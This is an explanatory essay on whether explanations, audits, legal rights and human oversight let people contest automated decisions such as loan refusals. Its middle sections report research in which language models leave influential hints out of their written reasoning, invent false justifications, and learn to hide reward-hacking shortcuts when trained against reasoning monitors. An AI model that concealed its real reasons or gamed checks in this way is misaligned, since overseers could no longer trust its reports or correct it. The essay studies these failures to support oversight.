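She gets past question 1. For question 2, her payments would be 300 + 1,400 = 1,700 dollars a month, and 1,700 ÷ 4,000 is 42.5%, which leads to question 3. Her deposit is too small, so the result is a refusal.

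The bank can tell her exactly why she was refused. She would have got the loan with an income of $4,250 or more, which would have brought her payments down to 40% of income or less. She would also have got it by cutting her debt payments by $100 a month or finding another $12,000 for the deposit. An auditor can be certain that the tree didn't use her old address, because none of its questions is about it. The tree doesn't show why the limit is 40% rather than 45%. To find that out, the auditor would have to look at the training procedure and the old loans used in training.

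However readable the tree is, it also can't show whether the bank had the right figures. Suppose the bank's figure for her monthly debt included $150 for a car loan she had finished paying off last month, because her credit file was out of date. Her payments would actually be 1,550 ÷ 4,000, or about 39% of her income, and with that figure the tree would have approved her at question 2. To find the error, a reviewer would need the logged inputs and help from someone who knew the loan had been paid off.

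### The same application and a neural network

Now suppose the bank uses a neural network, which receives the same figures and her past addresses. It gives her a score of 0.58, and the bank approves scores of 0.62 or more. The log contains the inputs, the model version, the score and the refusal. An auditor can use it to spot the outdated car loan and can rerun the saved model to confirm the score, but the log doesn't contain the reasons for that score.

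The auditor can learn more from the kind of rerun described earlier, changing one input at a time. The results, also invented, might look like this:

| Change to the application | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | Refuse |
| Income of $4,400 a month | 0.62 | Approve |
| Existing debts of $150 a month | 0.60 | Refuse |
| Deposit of 20% | 0.61 | Refuse |
| Former address in an average district | 0.63 | Approve |

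The difference between each new score and 0.58 is a simple influence score, a measure of how much an input affected the output. The old address has the largest, at 0.05. Because the test used the network that made the decision, it proves that the applicant would have got the loan if the form had shown a different former address. It doesn't prove racial discrimination, which also depends on who lives in those districts. The ranking also depends on the values the auditor tried. Income might have ranked first if the auditor had tried $4,800 instead of $4,400.

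A low influence score is weaker evidence than a high one. A different network might also read surnames, and mark an applicant down if either her surname or her address is common among people who defaulted. If both are common, changing only one makes no difference, because the network still marks her down for the other. Each therefore gets an influence score of zero, even though together they caused the refusal.

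Changing several inputs at once can reveal some of these cases. Creel discusses a popular method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which makes many altered copies of an application and collects the network's score for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving more importance to the copies most like the original. The inputs with the largest weights become a short list of reasons. In one medical example, the list for a diagnosis of flu is sneezing, headache and no fatigue.

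Creel thinks such a list gives people real access to the features that mattered in a particular case. It can also expose strange patterns, such as a system that treats toe injuries as a sign of short-sightedness. But the network never calculates LIME's weighted sum, and Creel calls this kind of account an "ersatz explanation". Like the simpler models discussed earlier, it is unfaithful wherever its sum and the network disagree. An auditor can check for disagreement on new copies of the application, and should expect a poor match where a small change in an input makes the network's score jump.

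The reruns also provide a counterfactual explanation, which is a statement of what would have led to a different decision. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved her if her income had been $4,400, and she could understand this without knowing anything about neural networks. But the bank would also have approved her if she had once lived somewhere else. If the bank mentioned her income in its letter and left out the address, the letter would be accurate, but she would have no way of knowing the fact she most needs in order to complain.

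The statement about income is also a weaker guarantee than it seems. With the decision tree, any income of $4,250 or more would have been enough. A neural network's score doesn't have to rise steadily with income unless its designers make it do so, so a test at $4,400 doesn't show what the network would decide at $4,600. A pay rise may also come with a new job, and the network might lower her score because she has been with her employer only a short time. By the time she applies again, the bank may have replaced the model.

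### Studying a network's internal activity

So far the auditor has looked only at the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also study the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Creel describes an early example in which Google researchers produced images showing the features a network used to identify objects. The images of dumbbells included arms, perhaps because every dumbbell in the training images had someone holding it. Accuracy figures alone would probably not have revealed this. A similar study of a lending network might show that it associates good borrowers with a particular part of town.

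Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a piece of information in a network's internal activity. To look for race, they could run the network on thousands of applications from people whose race they know, record the activity of one layer, and train the probe to predict race from it. If the probe succeeds on new applications, that layer contains information about race. But the network may not use that information in its decision. To find out, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the output changes. The same caution applies to the lending experiments described earlier, in which an applicant's university activated the same layers as an explicit statement of race.

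Probes can also reveal when a model settles on its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites experiments from the same year in which probing showed that some language models settle on an answer early but keep writing reasoning as if they were still working towards it. An overseer who read only the text would think the model reached its answer later than it did.

Google already uses probes as one of its safeguards while people use its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Probes suit live monitoring because they are small and don't rely on anything the model writes, but someone has to decide beforehand what to look for. The findings can also be hard to interpret. Greif describes this problem using the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between not seeing how a model works and not seeing what it represents. If researchers find a group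 of units that responds to certain addresses and lowers the score, they have learned something about how the network works, but the units could be tracking poverty, race or falling house prices.

### Reading the reasoning that a model writes

A network that only scores loan applications outputs just a number. Some lenders also use large language models, many of which write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems ideal for transparency because it is in plain language and exists before the decision. The model also uses the text as input when it produces its answer, so the text can affect the answer, unlike an explanation requested afterwards.

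A model's written reasoning may leave out something that influenced its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how often this happens. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their method and repeats it with other models. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint has almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it made a difference, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39%.

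Anthropic also ran an experiment that rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time, according to Young. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Inventing a reason is worse than leaving one out because an overseer may believe the invented one.

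Young's results are less bleak. He tested 12 models whose weights are publicly available on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

Part of the improvement may come from the test itself. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, nearly double its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge, another language model, may have used a looser standard. When he used a different method to judge the same cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. No single percentage therefore measures how faithful written reasoning is in general, but every version of the test found many omissions.

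Models mentioned a hint 79.4% of the time when it supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% when it was an expert's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given a certain answer before. Loan files often contain remarks like the last two, such as a branch manager's doubts about an applicant or a note that the bank refused her last year. Nobody has shown that models treat such remarks like hints in an exam question, but if they do, the influences they mention least often would be common in lending.

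Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers, using a rougher keyword search. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An overseer who can read the reasoning could therefore learn much more than an applicant who receives only the answer, and a bank that deletes the reasoning and saves only the answers loses the more informative part of the record.

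### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A language model's answer results from a vast number of small calculations, and any readable account must leave most of them out. A text that doesn't mention the hint may still accurately report other steps that led to the answer.

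Zaman and Srivastava tested three small language models, and the usual method classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then tested those texts in other ways, such as replacing the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed, or making the model unlearn individual steps of the reasoning. For some models, these tests showed that more than half of the texts classed as unfaithful did matter to the answer. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to dwell on the facts that favour his answer. They could also trace ideas related to the hint through the model's layers, using a technique that translates each layer's activity into words.

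Finally, Zaman and Srivastava had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as evidence that the model often leaves the hint out for lack of space. For hints given as metadata or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference, which looks more like real unfaithfulness.

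They are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. But their result with 16 attempts is less reassuring for an overseer than it sounds. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would still have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, if the attempts were independent. The overseer of a loan decision has the record of only one run. If the reasoning in that record covers income and debts but omits the old address, it doesn't help the applicant that another run might have included it. Like the bank's letter about her income, an explanation can fail her even if it is faithful about everything it contains.

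### When training changes what the model writes

Training models to reason properly in writing may not solve this problem, because they can learn to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to test, such as writing a program that passes the checks but doesn't work. References to shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

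Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. The model mentioned shortcuts less often as a penalty was applied to its reasoning, even though signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from only one pair of runs.

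Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. A regulator could make the same mistake with lenders. If it fined banks whenever a model's reasoning mentioned an applicant's old address, banks would have an incentive to train the model not to mention it, and the address might still influence decisions. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful.

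Other pressures may make written reasoning less informative even if developers are careful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that stronger base models are better at solving problems without writing any reasoning, and that some common training methods can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report, based on AISI's tests of new models, that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

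*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective for catching shortcuts than looking only at its actions and outputs. But a recent AISI test described by Exame had the opposite result. One OpenAI model checked records of another for violations in a simulated security task. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or an explanation. The reasoning may have made the violations seem justified, which can happen to human readers too.

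An auditor who wants to know whether the old address affected the applicant's loan therefore shouldn't rely on the model's written reasoning alone. The researchers in the hint experiments first established that a hint had mattered by asking the same question with and without it, and then read the reasoning. The auditor can do the same with the address, as long as the bank has kept the application and the model. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the auditor has to run both versions of the application many times and compare how often each is refused.

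## Do rights to inspection and human oversight let people correct wrong decisions?

Rerunning the refused application with a different address would answer the applicant's question, but only if the bank has kept the right records and someone can make it run the test. Both requirements depend on the law. The European Union has the most detailed legal duties of this kind, but those specific to AI did not yet bind lenders in December 2026.

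### What the law grants

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it worked and notice risks. Article 13 requires the supplier to describe the system's abilities and limits well enough for its customer to interpret the output, but in lending that customer is the bank rather than the loan applicant.

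The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that people overseeing a system in use be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the bank itself must choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. Most organisations must keep the system's logs for at least six months, while banks keep them under the rules for financial records. But the act is vague about what a credit system should log. Article 12 gives a detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. It also doesn't mention saving old versions of a model,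 so a bank could plausibly comply and still be unable to reproduce a refusal from last year.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use by the new date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet these duties. How long the exemption lasts will depend partly on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

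*Article 86*, also in the European Commission's text, gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it to explain its main elements and the role the system played. It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended start dates, doesn't list Article 86 among the delays, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines those systems has been postponed. The right also applies only where no other EU law grants the same one, which is one reason its practical effect will probably be limited, according to a contribution published by AlgoSoc.

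The other law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, and it entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It was unclear what this phrase required until a dispute over a phone contract reached the EU's highest court.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. One Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the EU court what the explanation should contain.

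The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). It might do this by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, as in the counterfactual explanations described earlier. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and the Swiss banking law centre CDBF notes that a detailed account of every stage of the calculation is not enough either, because the explanation is meant to let the person challenge the decision.

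By this standard, a letter that told the mortgage applicant about her income but left out her old address would probably be inadequate, because the address is personal data that the network used. If a company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the secret to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't make a blanket exemption from the right for trade secrets.

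German courts have since had to apply this to SCHUFA, a private credit agency that holds data on more than 68 million people. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) described four pending cases about how much SCHUFA must tell people about where their scores come from. Germany's top civil court decided them in October 2026. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data and can't refuse with a general claim of trade secrecy. The judges also criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. The four claimants still don't have a final result because a court in Dresden must rehear their cases.

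SCHUFA changed its credit scoring in March 2026. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* says that the agency went from about 250 pieces of data to 12 published criteria, with points that people can add up themselves, and connects the reform to the EU court's rulings on credit scoring. If the rulings did prompt the reform, the legal right to an explanation has helped more than the people who used it, because everyone with a SCHUFA file can now work out their score and see what would raise it. They still can't be sure what score a particular bank will accept.

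Regulators can also act for many people at once. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers with low customer ratings and drivers its system flagged for suspected fraud, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, which seems to describe the same case without naming the company, says that 171 people had complained and that no human had assessed the decisions. It warns other businesses that routinely approving whatever a system recommends is unlikely to count as human review.

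American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell refused applicants the specific principal reasons. If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must be factors it actually scored, and the lender can't omit a principal reason even if it would baffle the applicant. If a bank's neural network refused someone mainly because of an old address, the bank would have to say so. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, added that lenders must give these reasons however complex their algorithms are.

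But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The lender also has to know its own principal reasons in order to state them. As the reruns of the mortgage application showed, the ranking of a neural network's inputs depends on which changes the auditor tries, so two lenders with the same network could honestly give the same applicant different lists of reasons.

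### Two challenges to secret scores

An explanation is supposed to help people contest a decision. Two American court cases show that whether it does can depend heavily on how the decision-maker used the score.

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept the formulas and code secret even from the district, which admitted that it never checked the scores. When the teachers' union sued, its expert got far more access to the code than any teacher had but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one teacher's score alone, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores too.

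In May 2017 federal judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. He reasoned that they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy of relying on it, and he didn't order SAS to reveal its secrets. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

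Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had less success. He pleaded guilty to charges that included fleeing from the police, and his pre-sentence report contained COMPAS scores that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis could see the scores, his own answers to the questionnaire, and the criminal record that COMPAS had used. He couldn't see how the program weighted his answers and record, because its maker treated that as a trade secret.

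In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. He had been able to check the information that went into his scores, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence and said he would have imposed it without the scores. But the court required future reports to include written warnings, for instance that the formula is secret and that the scores describe groups of similar offenders and not individuals. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

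Neither the teachers nor Loomis learned the formula. The Houston judge saw that nobody, including the employer, could catch a mistake. The Wisconsin court thought a sentencing judge could, because a judge can set a score aside. Loomis could check the inputs for errors such as somebody else's conviction in his file, but that did not protect him against a bad formula. The court relied on the sentencing judge's discretion and the written warnings for that protection. Research gives little support to the court's assumption that people discount a score when they should.

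### Do overseers notice when the system is wrong?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, and that requiring an overseer can do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

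Making a system easier to read doesn't necessarily help people correct its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. In the main ones, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the arithmetic of a simple model that used only two facts about each apartment, while others saw a longer formula or no formula at all. People who saw the simple model were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at deciding when to follow it. People who could see a model's arithmetic were also worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers overloaded participants, who may have paid less attention to the apartment itself.

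Of the more recent experiments that look directly at discrimination, the closest to the mortgage case is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research service recruited 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated and another was programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight didn't prevent the first version's discrimination. The fair version led to less gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness and said they needed guidance on when to override the system.

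Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), which asked 528 people to screen job candidates of different races. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no race, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time in some conditions. Some remained vulnerable to the bias even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand had a modest benefit, making people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes, but most employers would give such a test once, if at all.

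Expertise and training don't remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could consult a language model's suggestions and were free to ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. The trial was small, but it tested whether people catch a system's errors, which is an overseer's job, and these doctors had the knowledge to catch them.

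Participants in these experiments knew that nobody's loan or health was at stake, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. But a real loan officer has hundreds of files to get through and a system that is usually right, and both make it easier to stop checking.

A reviewer can also make results worse by overruling the system too often. Suppose a system gets 95% of 1,000 decisions right, and a loan officer overrules 60% of its wrong decisions and 10% of its right ones. The officer corrects 30 of the 50 errors but spoils 95 of the 950 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%. If the system had been right only 70% of the time, the same officer would have raised accuracy to 81%. At these rates, oversight improves the results only when the system's accuracy is below about 86%.

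In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone also found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. AI systems have improved a great deal since most of those experiments, so a general reviewer probably adds accuracy on fewer tasks now.

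Human review can still help when the applicant brings new information. The officer in the example reviews everyone and has only the information the system has. An applicant who appeals may know that the bank's figures include a car loan she has paid off, and can bring the receipt. Reviews that begin with a complaint should therefore find more errors per file, provided that applicants know enough to complain. An applicant whose score the network lowered because of an old address has no such proof, and won't think to mention the address unless the bank does. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes the related point that explanations under Article 86 have to equip people to challenge decisions.

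Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, warn that a poor interface or time pressure can make an override unusable in practice. They want public bodies to specify in their contracts when a person must confirm a decision and how that person can reject it, and to test this with real users before accepting the system. They haven't tried this approach yet. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss failures in how people and the system work together. For example, a log might show that an officer confirmed a refusal but not whether the officer opened the file.

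### Who takes the blame

Automation bias is mostly a matter of attention and trust, but an official without this bias can still go along with a machine. As Bostrom and Yudkowsky foresaw, the official may just want to be able to blame the machine if something goes wrong.

With invented numbers, it is easy to see how strong this motive could be. Let *p* be the probability, in the official's own judgement, that the machine is wrong. If following a wrong recommendation costs the official 2 units of blame, and wrongly overruling a right one costs 10, the expected costs are:

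- following the machine: 2 × *p*
- overruling it: 10 × (1 − *p*)

Overruling is the safer choice for the official only when *p* is above 10/12, or about 83%. An official who is 70% confident that the machine is wrong still does better by following it. More training or a clearer explanation would help only if it made the official very confident.

Alex Albright found signs of this in American courts in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023). Bail judges in Kentucky received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions about 40% more common. Albright thinks the recommendations protected judges from blame, because if a released defendant committed a violent crime, the judge could point out that the algorithm had advised release. The judges therefore seem to have responded to more than the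 information in the score.

A human operator can also be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such an operator. A bank could give a junior employee thirty seconds to review each file, then blame that employee when something goes wrong. Unlike the people Bostrom and Yudkowsky described, the employee is not protected from blame, but the applicant gets no more help. In both cases, the person who can change the decision did not choose the system or set its workload.

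The AI Act requires that overseers have authority, but someone with the authority to overrule a system may still expect trouble for using it. A bank could reduce this pressure to agree with the system by requiring written reasons for confirming a refusal as well as for reversing one, and by checking a random sample of both. Officials could then no longer avoid scrutiny by agreeing.

### Seeing a system and being able to change it

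In *Seeing without knowing*, first published in 2016, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued more generally that people expect too much from transparency. The article lists ten limits of the ideal and challenges the common assumption that someone who can see into a system will understand it and be able to govern it. An organisation can release so much material that nobody finds the important part, or the system may change before anyone understands it. Even a person who understands everything may have no power over the people responsible. Ananny and Crawford warn that disclosure then leaves individuals to find problems, while nobody has a duty to fix them.

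In Houston, the school district had already said that it couldn't correct a single teacher's score, so publishing SAS's code would not have been enough for a teacher who found a mistake in hers. The teachers needed someone who could stop the district from using the scores, and the lawsuit provided that even though the code stayed secret from them and the public. Disclosure has worked better with SCHUFA, but courts backed it there. People can now recalculate their SCHUFA scores and check their data in a free account.

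In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) call transparency meaningful only if an institution can technically produce it, it connects to people's lives, and it makes some action possible. By that test, a refusal letter that identifies the incorrect entry in a credit file and where to send the correction is far more useful than one that gives "length of residence" as the reason.

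Transparency is still useful because someone who can't see the basis for a decision usually can't contest it. Ananny and Crawford argue that inspection must come with a remedy. Their argument counts against a policy that only requires disclosure, or that adds an overseer with no power to change the system.

### Proving that the announced rule was followed

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll doubts that individual explanations are the right thing to ask for. A letter to one applicant can't show how a bank treats black and white applicants as groups, which was the point of the test with ten applications. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because the people who deployed it must have had some reason to think it fit for the job. Outsiders can demand those reasons, along with the system's design goals and test results, even if nobody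 can follow its inner workings. In his view, an organisation that deploys a system without being able to supply them is guilty of malpractice.

An earlier article by Kroll and six colleagues, *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), deals with a narrower worry. A bank might announce one rule and quietly use another for certain customers. The obvious remedy is to publish the rule, but the bank may want to protect a trade secret or keep applicants from gaming the system. Kroll and colleagues show that a bank can prove it applied the same fixed rule to everyone without publishing the rule. It works roughly like this:

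1. Before it accepts applications, the bank saves its complete rule in a file, together with a long random number. For a neural network, the file would include all the weights.
2. The bank runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. This is called a commitment.
3. When it decides a case, the bank gives the applicant a mathematical proof that the rule behind the published string, applied to her data, produces the decision she received.

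The commitment stops the bank from replacing the rule later, because changing a single character in the file would change the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. It also keeps the rule secret, since nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the secret were just a limit on debt between 1% and 100% of income, a curious applicant could hash all 100 possible rules and see which string matched.

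The proof in the third step is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard example, a friend with normal sight proves to a colour-blind man that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour, although they look identical to him. The man hides the balls behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. His friend then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have to guess, and would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers, the man can be confident that the colours differ, although he never learns which ball is red. Proofs about computer programs use more complicated mathematics for the same purpose. Generating them for a large neural network takes far more computing than running the network, so the method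 suits simple rules better.

The United States gives out some immigrant visas through a random lottery. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel the results because a programming error had drawn about 90% of the winners from people who applied in the first two days. This error shows why someone might want proof that a draw followed the promised procedure, and Kroll and colleagues describe how to design a lottery that lets entrants check this.

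A commitment would also help a court examine a trade secret, as the EU court requires when a company refuses to explain a decision. The company could give the judge its file and the random number, and the judge could have someone compute the string and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the file contained the rule in force when the company refused the applicant, rather than a more favorable version written for the trial.

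The main objection is that a bad rule can pass such a test if it is applied to everyone. If a network marks down everybody who once lived in a poor district, the bank can prove that it applied the same rule to all applicants. In Houston, a proof could have shown that SAS used one formula for every teacher, but not that the formula measured good teaching. It wouldn't have revealed errors in the data either, unless teachers could check the data behind their own scores.

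Kroll and colleagues recognise that applying a rule consistently doesn't make it fair. Besides checking consistency, their method lets a bank prove that its secret rule has a certain property, for example that changing an applicant's stated race never changes the decision. But the bank in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story could have truthfully supplied that proof, since its algorithm never received the applicants' race. To discover the role of old addresses, somebody would have had to suspect it beforehand and ask for a proof about addresses, or compare the results for black and white applicants. In a later article, Kroll calls for this kind of outside testing. He gives the example of a credit model that has learned to favour well-dressed borrowers. Nice clothes may go with a higher income, but they don't make anyone more likely to repay, and he thinks a proper review should reject the model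 however consistently the lender applies it.

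## What does following precedent do for the people a court governs?

Proof that a bank applied the same rule to everyone does little to reassure people if the rule is bad. Yet judges in common law countries such as Britain and the United States, where much of the law comes from past court decisions, regularly apply rules they think are mistaken. They do so because of stare decisis, the principle Bostrom and Yudkowsky use to explain why predictability matters.

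*Philosophical Foundations of Precedent* (Endicott, Kristjánsson and Lewis, 2023) explains why following precedent is puzzling. If an earlier court decided correctly, today's court can reach the same result for the same reasons, without relying on the earlier case. If the earlier court made a mistake, today's court would seem to do better by correcting it. Either way, it is hard to see what the earlier decision contributes. Individuals rarely feel bound by their own past decisions. Someone who realises that they chose the wrong mortgage last time, for example, doesn't think they have to choose it again.

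### How one decision binds another

A precedent comes from a case in which the law itself was in dispute. Most lawsuits set no precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the two sides in such lawsuits agree on the law and argue about what happened, so the court only has to decide whose account to believe.

How strongly a precedent binds depends on which court set it, and a lower court must follow the courts above it. *The Foreshadow Docket*, a review of the Endicott collection, quotes the constitutional scholar Richard Fallon on the rule in the United States, where lower courts must keep applying even a demonstrably wrong Supreme Court precedent until the Supreme Court overrules it, stripping it of its authority.

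A court also gives weight to its own past decisions, but it has more freedom to abandon them. To overrule one, its judges usually need a reason beyond believing it was wrong, such as that the mistake is plain. The highest English court long left it to Parliament to correct its decisions. It gave up that position in 1966, as Schauer notes in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*.

The only part of a judgment that binds later courts is the *ratio decidendi*, or holding, which is the court's ruling on the disputed point of law. Anything else the judges say, such as an opinion about a situation that hasn't arisen, is *obiter dicta*. Later courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

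Judges seldom state the holding in one sentence, so later courts have to work out what it was and how far it reaches. In one British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court ruled that the manufacturer could be liable to her even though they had no contract. A later judge might take this as a ruling about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A clothing manufacturer would need to know which reading applies. American courts don't share a test for identifying a holding. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) lists four that the Supreme Court has suggested in recent years, including the main reason for the outcome and any proposition in the reasoning that led to it.

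Even when a holding covers a new case, the judge may be able to distinguish the precedent by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustee, who holds property for another person's benefit, wrongly gives it to a woman who does not know about the wrongdoing. A court rules that she must return it because she paid nothing. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing, but she has since used the property as security for a loan, so the court may let her keep it. The later ruling must keep the conditions in the earlier holding, add to them, and still support the earlier result. Any court can distinguish a precedent in this way, including a lower court that cannot overrule it.

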